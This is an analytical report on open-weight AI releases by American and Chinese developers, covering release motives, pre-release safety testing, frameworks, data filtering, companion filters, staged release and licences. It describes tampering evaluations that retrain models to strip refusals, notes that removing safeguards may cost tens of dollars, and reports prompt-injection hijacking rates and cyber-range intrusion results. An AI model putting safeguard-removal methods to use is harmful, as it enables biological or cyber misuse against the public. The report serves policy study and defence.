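In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Nolan, 2025). Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model the following April. A news report in Jewish World Review gives a more commercial explanation, which is that after Llama disappointed, Meta began to favour models it could keep to itself and charge for.

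In his August 2026 essay, "The Future is for Everyone", Zuckerberg argued for a return to open models, saying that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. He also presented American open models as a challenge to DeepSeek and Moonshot and asked Washington for support, as Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) linked the timing to the fact that Meta's new AI laboratory was now up and running. The essay also set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

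Growing concern about risk cannot easily explain this sequence. AI became much more capable between the two statements, so the danger Zuckerberg cited in 2025 should have concerned him more in 2026. Meta held back its strongest model, Muse Wonder, when it published Muse Spark Open in October. It may have done so out of caution, or because it wanted attention from developers but still needed something to sell.

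OpenAI said it released gpt-oss to reach smaller organisations and poorer countries that could not afford or adapt closed models, and to have more of the world build on American AI. Competition from China probably mattered too. Less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a public question session that the company had been on the wrong side of history over open models, but that changing this was not its highest priority. OpenAI gave up little revenue by releasing gpt-oss because it kept its stronger models closed.

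### Do companies publish when they are behind?

One simple hypothesis could explain releases in both countries: companies publish their best models when they are behind and withhold them when they lead. A company that is behind has fewer paying customers to lose and needs attention more, while a leader can charge for something nobody else has. The table applies this hypothesis to decisions by four developers, where "behind" means behind the best closed models available at the time.

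| Decision | Position at the time | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta publishes Llama 2 to Llama 4, 2023–2025 | Behind | Yes |
| Meta withholds Muse Spark, April 2026 | Behind | No |
| Meta publishes Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Behind, with a stronger model on sale | Partly |
| Alibaba withholds its flagships, April and May 2026 | Behind, and recently overtaken by Chinese rivals in coding | No |
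| Alibaba publishes Qwen3.8-Max, August 2026 | Behind | Yes |
| Moonshot withholds Kimi K1.5, January 2025 | Behind | No |
| Moonshot publishes its flagships from Kimi K2 onward | Behind closed models, sometimes ahead of all open ones | Yes |
| OpenAI withholds its flagships | At or near the front | Yes |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, August 2025 | At or near the front, with stronger models of its own | Partly |

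The three clear exceptions are all companies that were behind but withheld their models anyway. Alibaba fits the pattern worst, because its managers became less willing to pay for open models after rivals overtook Qwen. No company in the table published its best model while it led the field, which is consistent with the claim that leaders withhold. But that claim has had few tests, since the leaders have all been American companies with profitable services to protect.

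The hypothesis also explains changes in release policy poorly. Moonshot and Z.ai were behind both before and after July 2025, so being behind cannot be the reason they started publishing weights.

A better guide to whether a company publishes its weights is how much it expects to lose by giving up exclusive sales. Z.ai kept its models closed while it expected its business to depend on selling them to Chinese companies. ByteDance, which Li says dominates API sales in China, has more to lose from letting others host its models. Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights when it wanted to start charging for access. This explanation fits more of the cases, but it is also easier to fit to them afterwards, because outsiders rarely know what a company expected. It also implies that Chinese developers may publish less as their own services become more profitable, even if they remain behind US developers.

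Chinese developers have said little about safety when explaining why they publish weights. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of highly capable AI never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting with investors, though they had come to ask about the business. When ChinaTalk asked Li about emotional dependence on chatbots, he said that few people at Z.ai were looking into it yet and that the company first had to catch up with the best closed models. A senior engineer at Z.ai did argue to Cheung and Wang that publishing adds little risk, because few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a dangerous scale, and the one country that does, the United States, already has stronger models.

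A developer with a commercial motive for publishing weights may test the model carefully beforehand or not at all. OpenAI had a commercial reason to publish gpt-oss and still tested it for misuse first.

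## What developers test and disclose before publishing weights

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested the model on written questions about biological threats. The version meant for the public scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI also retrained a copy to comply and to be as good at biology as possible, and that copy scored higher than the human experts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports both results.

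On dangerous topics, testing a model as shipped mostly measures how reliably it refuses, while a tampering evaluation measures what an attacker could get out of it once the refusals are removed. A company can run both kinds of test without publishing the results, or publish detailed refusal scores without ever having tried to remove the refusals. According to Wallace and colleagues, Google and Meta had estimated the possible harm from earlier Gemma and Llama models by how often the models refused unsafe requests.

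### What ten developers reported in 2025

Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports and model cards (the documents that developers publish alongside a model) of ten popular open-weight models. They used Hugging Face's download counts from 15 October 2025 to find the ten organisations with the most total downloads among those that had released a general-purpose language model that year, and chose the most downloaded model from each. Neither Meta nor Moonshot is among the ten.

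The survey covers five safeguards that still matter once anyone can download the weights:

- curating the training data for safety
- training that makes a model's safeguards harder to remove
- tampering evaluations
- releasing the model in stages
- methods for tracing where copies of a model end up and how people have changed them

For each safeguard, the survey records how much space each developer gave it, from no mention to a dedicated section or paper. None of the ten developers mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. The table gives the results for the other two.

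| Model | Developer | Data curation for safety | Tampering evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai (China) | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML (China) | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google (US) | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (US) | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
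| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia (US) | Paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft (US) | Paragraph | No mention |
| Granite-3.3 | IBM (US) | Dedicated section | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research (South Korea) | No mention | No mention |

All five American developers wrote something about data curation, but only one of the four Chinese developers did. OpenAI was the only one of the ten developers to report a tampering evaluation, so the American lead there comes from one company. Google disclosed as little about Gemma 3 as Alibaba did about Qwen3.

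The survey also covers six image and video generators that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, and Alibaba, the developer of Wan, each wrote a few sentences about data curation. The developers of the other four, including Tencent in China and Stability AI in Britain, mentioned none of the five safeguards.

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing, and note that they did not judge the quality of what developers described. For instance, some of the paragraphs on data curation concern later stages of training rather than the removal of dangerous material at the start. The survey also leaves out filters that developers publish alongside a model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, because users can choose not to install them.

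A blank entry is stronger evidence that a developer skipped tampering evaluations than that it skipped data filtering. A developer could easily filter its data without reporting it. A serious tampering evaluation takes a lot of work, and a company with a reassuring result would probably want credit for it. A company with an alarming result would have a reason not to disclose it, so the blanks suggest, but don't prove, that few developers ran such tests.

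DeepSeek disclosed more about R1 in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper with a safety report in its supplementary material. DeepSeek had tested R1 on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages, and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. It rated the model's safety without DeepSeek's filters as moderate, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and higher with the filters running. It also acknowledged that further training could undermine the model's protections, but its tests covered the model as released.

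### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had planned to publish gpt-oss in July 2025. On 11 July Altman postponed the release to allow more safety tests, and the model came out on 5 August.

The worst-case study examined whether a skilled attacker could retrain gpt-oss to reach "High" capability, OpenAI's term for a model that significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a model is High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The study also examined whether releasing gpt-oss would give the public a more dangerous open-weight model than any already available.

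Wallace and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss if they had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team acted as the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods. One retrained version almost never refused unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The team also retrained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They did not do this for AI self-improvement, OpenAI's third category of severe risk, because they judged the model to be far from the High level in that category.

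Most attackers would need a far smaller budget than OpenAI's to remove refusals. Casper and colleagues estimate that stripping a model's safeguards may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. OpenAI used its budget to estimate how much new dangerous ability an attacker could add.

For comparison, the team used a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, collaborated on four more tests. It finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its comparison with open-weight models covers only DeepSeek's.

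| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against the Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Questions about laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Written questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting experiments | Lower | Clearly higher |
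| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with web browsing |

Even after retraining, gpt-oss did not match human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. At hacking, the retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI considered well below the High level. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored the same as or close to the released version of gpt-oss, which was tested without web browsing.

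OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, examined the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to publish.

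The study did not retrain the Chinese models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could get out of them. A fairer comparison would have made gpt-oss look less exceptional, which would have helped OpenAI's case.

The study's other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, although SecureBio's involvement makes this less of a concern. The retrained model may also have been only slightly below the High level. It did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests, and by the time of the release OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Finally, the study could show only what 2025 training methods would achieve. The weights are still available, and anyone retraining gpt-oss in 2026 can use better methods and get help from better models.

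### Chinese models as the baseline for American releases

The three open-weight models in OpenAI's main comparison were all Chinese, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI put more emphasis on marginal risk than in its earlier launches because it could do little to intervene after publishing the weights. The case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depended partly on the Chinese companies' earlier releases. If those companies had kept their models closed, the retrained gpt-oss would have been further ahead of any other model the public could download. OpenAI would still have found it below the High level, so the Chinese releases made the decision easier but were not the only grounds for it.

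Meta used similar reasoning a year later for its small Muse Glimmer model. The August 2026 model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, compares the model with two others of similar size and with Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3, whose weights had been public for two weeks.

| Test (percent correct) | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
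| Human pathogens | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Laboratory protocols | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

Kimi K3 also scored higher on the two remaining tests, which cover hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release" because it was weaker than larger open-weight models.

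For someone who can't run Kimi K3, a better baseline is the best other public model that fits on the same machine as Muse Glimmer. Muse Glimmer runs on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K3 is about ninety times its size. People without the hardware for Kimi K3 can use it only by renting access from a hosting company, which may filter their requests. Meta's conclusion still holds with the better baseline, but it depends on Google's Gemma 4, which beats Muse Glimmer on four of the six tests, rather than on Moonshot's Kimi K3.

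Each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, whether or not anyone tested it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss carefully, but its conclusion still relied on comparisons with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose developers reported no tampering evaluation. A Chinese developer can now, in turn, cite gpt-oss or Muse Spark Open as evidence that its own model adds little risk. The small steps that Bengio and colleagues warn about could therefore accumulate without any company being careless by its own standards.

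OpenAI has written a version of this reasoning into its rules. The April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, which defines the High level, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. One company's caution does achieve less when others publish anyway, but the clause lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard.

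### What the written frameworks require

Meta probably has the most detailed public rules for testing a model before opening its weights. The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model is high risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario that leads to catastrophe, such as a small group with little skill making a known weapon. Meta may release such a model only after showing that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

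Those safeguards must be strong enough for the way Meta plans to release the model. Testers assume that attackers can only send prompts to a closed model. Before an open-weight release, they must also consider attackers who train the model further, and must themselves train it in the dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do. Meta has therefore committed in writing to the kind of test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

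Under the framework, Meta also treats a model's hacking risk as moderate or lower if the model, given ten attempts at each task, solves fewer than 75 percent of simple hacking challenges in every category. If a model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally treats it as high risk and will not release it before running more realistic tests. Meta's example of adequate safeguards in biology is a model that responds safely to at least 80 percent of the questions on one test, and to at least 40 percent when testers use a typical set of attacks. A model could meet that standard and still respond unsafely to up to 60 percent of the questions under attack. Once the weights are public, the most important measure is how much retraining the model's refusals can withstand, and Meta sets no minimum for it.

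When Meta revised the framework, it widened the definition of high risk, which in February 2025 had applied mainly to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. But it also loosened the instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". That change is reasonable for closed models, but for open-weight models it depends on how strictly Meta applies its own test. Under a strict reading, a high-risk model could almost never qualify for open release if enough training can undo any model's safeguards, as Casper and colleagues believe. A looser reading would let refusal training count as a sufficient safeguard because removing it takes some effort, and the framework allows Meta to consider the cost and other barriers an attacker would face.

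Meta's baselines for judging risk are also in tension. Its definition of a catastrophic outcome compares what people could do with AI to what they could do without any general-purpose AI. By that standard, the existence of Kimi K3 is no reason to consider Muse Glimmer safer. Yet Meta cited Kimi K3 and other large open-weight models in its reasoning in Muse Glimmer's model card, and its framework calls for comparing each new model with similar ones from other companies.

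OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for the same kinds of danger and requires safeguards before the company deploys a model that reaches the High threshold. The gpt-oss study is the best evidence of how OpenAI applies those thresholds to open weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead recommends a level of protection against weight theft for each dangerous capability. Publishing the weights would defeat that protection, so the framework implies a limit on open release. This limit has little practical effect on the much weaker Gemma models.

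Chinese developers have mostly made shorter, collective promises. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, look for severe dangers by attacking their own models, and be open about what the models can and cannot do. These commitments are general and lack the capability thresholds that the American companies use.

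Z.ai has committed itself to more than Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, alongside Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories promised to publish thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign in Seoul. Z.ai staff also co-wrote the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues.

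The American companies are clearly ahead in their written commitments, which have some value because outsiders can hold a company to a specific promise. But all these documents leave the release decision to the company. At Meta, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a release. Özcan and colleagues found large differences in safety practice between developers and between jurisdictions, and no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly.

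### Practice in 2026

Muse Glimmer, one of Meta's two open releases of 2026, fell outside the company's detailed framework. The framework applies only to "Frontier AI", which roughly means models that are likely to be more dangerous than existing ones or that took an enormous amount of computation to train. Muse Glimmer was weaker than Muse Spark, so Meta assessed it voluntarily, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas.

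Only the chemical and biological rating came from tests of Muse Glimmer itself. Meta inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control from those of the original Muse Spark, reasoning that the smaller model was broadly weaker. That inference is plausible for raw ability, but Muse Spark was a closed model when Meta rated it, and the framework sets a tougher hacking test for open weights that includes retraining. Meta reported no tampering evaluation in the card. It referred readers to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* for a fuller description of its methods, but that report documents the testing of the closed model.

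Some of the other tests were poorly suited to a downloadable model. When Meta tested Muse Glimmer for everyday safety problems, it ran the model with filters on prompts and answers. The results apply to a product that a responsible company might build with Muse Glimmer, but not to a copy that someone runs privately without those filters.

The card includes one direct comparison of American and Chinese models on safety. In a test of whether hidden instructions could hijack a model while it carried out a task, attacks succeeded 28.4 percent of the time against Muse Glimmer, 25.6 percent against Gemma 4 and 40.3 percent against Qwen3.6, the Chinese model. Qwen3.6 also did worst in a test of protecting private information. Meta was testing a competitor's model, and neither weakness has much to do with mass casualties, but these are differences in the models themselves and not just in what their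 developers documented.

Muse Spark Open, Meta's much larger October release, is the more important case. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. Meta evaluated the closed version 1.1 in July and could not rule out that, without safeguards, it was high risk in biology and chemistry, and in hacking (*Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*). Under the April framework, opening the weights of a model with that rating would require safeguards that hold up against an attacker who retrains it.

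When Meta announced the release of Muse Spark Open, it said that the model had received extra safety training because its weights would be public, and that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta had evaluated it under a document with a new name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the April rules may no longer have applied in the same form. Meta pointed readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". In the announcement, Meta did not give a risk rating for the model before safeguards were applied, or say whether it had retrained the model to test those safeguards.

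Meta may have had good answers to both questions. Further tests may have ruled out the high rating, or the safeguards may have proved tougher than most. On 15 October, however, people could download the weights but not yet read the full report, so outside criticism of the report can affect only the next release. OpenAI published its gpt-oss findings together with the weights. Outsiders could therefore check the reasoning at once, though it was too late for them to influence the decision to release the model.

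The survey by Casper and colleagues closed before DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.8, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Gemma 4 came out, so its blank entries don't apply to those models. At least one blank is out of date, because Z.ai has since described its staged release of GLM-5.3. Moonshot's recent release delays leave time for final checks but are not evidence that anyone ran them. A company could equally use the delay to earn revenue as the only supplier.

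In November, Z.ai gave safety as its reason for holding back the weights of GLM-5.4, which was unusual for a Chinese developer. The "necessary safety hardening" it described could mean a tampering evaluation followed by fixes, or just more refusal training that users could later remove. Z.ai would learn what an attacker could do with the model only from the tampering evaluation.

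## Safeguards built into the weights or written into the licence

Z.ai promised to harden GLM-5.4 before publishing its weights. A developer has only a few ways to do that. Data filtering and refusal training change the model itself, so every downloaded copy starts out with them. Companion filters, staged release and licence terms are separate from the model, and someone with a private copy can ignore them. The table gives examples from both countries.

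| Safeguard | What it hinders | On a downloaded copy | Chinese example | American example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Learning dangerous knowledge or skills | Stays, but retraining can add the knowledge | Kimi K3.1 Pro | gpt-oss |
| Refusal training | Casual harmful requests | Stays until someone removes it | Most models | Most models |
| Tamper-resistant training | Removal of the other safeguards | Makes an attack more expensive | None reported in 2025 | None reported in 2025 |
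| Companion filter | Harmful requests and answers in a product | Works only if the operator installs it | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Staged release | Publishing before problems come to light | Ends at publication | GLM-5.3 | GPT-2, in 2019 |
| Use restrictions in the licence | Misuse by people who fear legal action | Still binding, but hard to enforce | DeepSeek-V3, in 2024 | Llama 4 |

### Data filtering

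A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes afterwards and leaves that knowledge in the weights, so a little retraining can make it accessible again. In data filtering, the developer uses software before pretraining to remove documents on dangerous subjects, such as how to make a virus more contagious. An attacker then has to collect the missing material and teach it to the model, which takes more data and skill than undoing refusal training.

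O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats without reducing their performance on unrelated subjects. This effect withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. The filter took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model, according to Casper and colleagues, but it removed many harmless documents.

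OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It reused filters from GPT-4o to screen the training text for hazardous biology, but Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case study as evidence that the filtering was ineffective.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The studies used different filters, and Casper and colleagues suspect that such details matter a great deal, though developers rarely disclose how much text they removed. OpenAI's team also had the company's best training methods and a large budget for its attack, while O'Brien and colleagues simulated a much poorer attacker. If that explains the gap, filtering will slow down a small group far more than a well-funded laboratory. Model size may also matter. Larger models learn more from each example, but nobody knows whether they therefore need stricter filters.

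Filtering seems to last longest when the developer removes a whole field of science or engineering from the training data. It has little effect on a model's knowledge of narrow scientific topics, or on general habits such as toxic language. A model may also work out a dangerous fact from harmless pieces that the filter let through. And the developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a training run that it can't afford to repeat.

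Computer security is harder to filter than biology. A text that explains how attackers exploit a memory error also teaches programmers how to prevent one. Few customers would notice if a model knew nothing about enhancing viruses, but a model that knew nothing about security would write unsafe code. Coding is one of the main things developers sell. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an open problem. Moonshot provided some figures on it in October 2026.

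### Kimi K3.1 Pro

As Moonshot increased the training that turned Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot traced this to security-related text in its mid-training data, which a model studies between pretraining and the final stage, and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from what works. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Its aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

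Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice, with the usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

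| Model | Tasks solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |

Filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks. But the released model still scored almost 48 points higher than K3, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. Either the filter missed a lot of security material, or most of the new hacking ability came from general training in coding and problem-solving. The second explanation is more troubling for developers, because they could then remove the ability only by making the model worse at programming.

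The small cut may still have mattered for marginal risk. DeepSeek had published V4.1-Flash in September, so anyone could already download a model that solved 85.7 percent of these tasks, and filtering kept K3.1 Pro from beating that score. Moonshot emphasised a weaker argument, that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It is weaker because those models come with controls that a download lacks. However, the comparison with V4.1-Flash covers only one kind of task, and K3.1 Pro could be more dangerous at others.

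UK AISI has since tested K3.1 Pro on a different kind of task. In UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, the institute reports results from three cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to break into. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

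| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network, starting inside it | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Similar network, starting from outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Each of K3.1 Pro's successful runs cost about $42. The ranges had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks could be harder to break into. The differences between the two models mean little because there were so few attempts.

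These results show that K3.1 Pro can still hack capably after filtering, but they don't show how much the filtering achieved. UK AISI had no unfiltered version for comparison and did not test exploit development, the skill Moonshot's benchmark measures. A model can break into a network by combining stolen passwords and known weaknesses, without writing a new exploit.

It is also unclear whether further training would restore what the filter removed, though there are reasons to expect it would. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their text before the models had learned anything, whereas Moonshot filtered only the later training of an existing model. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced software for running K3 and training it further by reinforcement learning, available the day the weights were released. An attacker would still need suitable exercises and enough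 hardware to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Many attackers wouldn't bother to retrain the released model, because it already solves four-fifths of the tasks. An attacker who retrained it might exceed 90.5 percent, since Moonshot's unfiltered version came from general training, not from an attempt to maximise hacking ability. Only a tampering evaluation could show how high retraining would push the score.

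Filtering also hinders defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably also somewhat less useful for showing a software team that a flaw is serious.

### Refusal training and tamper resistance

K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks in UK AISI's tests. According to Faisal, the institute used the model through Moonshot's API, without a jailbreak or modification. The model therefore had no working refusals for an attacker to remove for this kind of request, and filtering was the only safeguard in the weights that made any difference.

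Refusals would not have stopped a determined attacker for long, but they have some value on a downloadable model. They deter people who act on impulse or don't know that altered copies exist. They also protect businesses that put the model into a product without adding filters. Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open probably consisted mostly of training it to refuse. In its announcement, Meta reported strong results and did not mention data filtering, though it may have used it.

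Tamper-resistant training is meant to make such safeguards last. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attacker's retraining during development, then adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks fail. In a related approach, called unlearning, the developer tries to erase dangerous knowledge that the model has already absorbed, which is difficult. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as existing methods applied after pretraining.

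A tamper-resistant model may resist only the attacks its developer simulated, and an attacker can try others for as long as the weights exist. Developers' reports in 2025 do not mention the technique, perhaps because developers sensibly judged it immature. That leaves data filtering as the only tested way to keep a model's capabilities limited after someone removes its refusals.

### Companion filters

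Some developers publish a second, smaller model that checks the main model's prompts and answers. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in September 2025, in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It labels each prompt or answer safe, unsafe or controversial, and one version checks an answer while the main model is still writing it.

OpenAI followed a month later with gpt-oss-safeguard, a filter that applies the operator's written prohibitions to each case. The operator can change these rules by editing the text, whereas older filters need retraining, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard open source models for flexible AI safety*. The filter comes in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence.

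A school that runs a chatbot for its pupils could use either filter effectively, because it controls the computer and wants the filter. Casper and colleagues consider such tools very valuable to release but trivial to disable.

Companion filters could do more against catastrophic misuse when a model is too large for most people to run themselves, because they have to rely on hosting companies, which can install a filter. But large models are becoming easier to run without a hosting company. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers, so a small, well-equipped group can use it at home, where no hosting company would notice what the group is doing.

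### Staged release and Moonshot's delay

Casper and colleagues describe staged release as a chance to watch for unexpected uses while use is limited, and to change the safeguards or the release plan before publishing the weights. Any protection from limiting use ends when the weights are published, but fixes made before then remain in them. Staged release works only if someone is looking for problems and the developer is willing to postpone or cancel publication.

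Moonshot's delays of 11 days for Kimi K3 and 12 days for K3.1 Pro could have served that purpose, and the first gave outsiders a chance to test the model before its open release. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested K3's hacking abilities. Their assessment describes the model as due for open release by 27 July, which suggests that they did at least some of the testing while the weights were still private.

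Little suggests that Moonshot used the time as a safety check, though. On launch day, it set the deadline for releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, before any outside test or customer report could have influenced the decision. The data filtering can't explain the wait either, because Moonshot had to do it during training. UK AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro more than a month after the weights came out.

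The delays may have had more to do with engineering. According to LMSYS, K3's unusual design broke most of the assumptions in the software that runs large models, and the software's developers worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to prepare for the release. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei also prepared its chips to run K3.1 Pro. Moonshot has not explained the delays, so this is a guess, but partners would need about that much time and a firm release date.

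A firm date is useful to partners and customers but makes staged release a weaker safeguard. Z.ai gave no date for GLM-5.4, which frustrates people who want the weights but leaves the company free to act on what it finds. Its staged release of GLM-5.3, with vetted security partners testing first, is closer to what Casper and colleagues have in mind than Moonshot's fixed release date is.

### Licences

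A licence sets the terms on which people may use, change and share the weights. Its commercial limits protect the developer's income or reputation, while its limits on harmful use are meant to protect everyone else. People who call a licence "restrictive" often mean only the commercial limits.

| Licence | Models | Commercial limits | Limits on harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5 | None, but users must keep the copyright notice | None |
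| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3, gpt-oss | None, but users must keep notices and mark changed files | None in the licence; OpenAI adds a short policy requiring users to obey the law |
| Llama 4 licence | Llama 4 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; products must display "Built with Llama" | A policy forbids uses such as weapons development and malware |
| Muse Model License | Muse Spark Open | Free for many developers, with limited commercial terms | None mentioned in Meta's announcement |

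The MIT and Apache licences come from ordinary software and let people do almost anything with the weights, including sell them. Both apply the same terms to every user, whether a hospital or a weapons laboratory. The main practical difference is that Apache 2.0 also grants users a licence to any patents they need, and withdraws it from anyone who sues over patents in the same work.

Moonshot has been tightening its commercial terms. It published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one added requirement, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls the K3 licence restrictive. TechInformed reports that its commercial and branding conditions don't apply to companies using the model internally. These terms help Moonshot earn money from its models,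 but they don't stop a private group from using K3 to attack a power station.

When DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, its model licence banned military use and various kinds of harm. A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the plain MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. On paper, Meta's Llama terms were therefore stricter about misuse than those of the leading Chinese models of 2025, but they were also stricter than OpenAI's terms for gpt-oss.

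How much this difference matters depends on enforcement. Commercial limits are fairly easy to enforce against a large company, because its products are public and it has money and a reputation to lose. Limits on harmful use apply mainly to people who hide what they are doing. Developing a biological weapon is already a serious crime, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone willing to risk prison.

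In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model. Meta's policy prohibited military use and the company called the project unauthorised, but it could not take back the weights. Since Llama 3.2, the policy has also forbidden people to remove a model's safety measures, yet copies of Llama models altered in this way are easy to find on Hugging Face.

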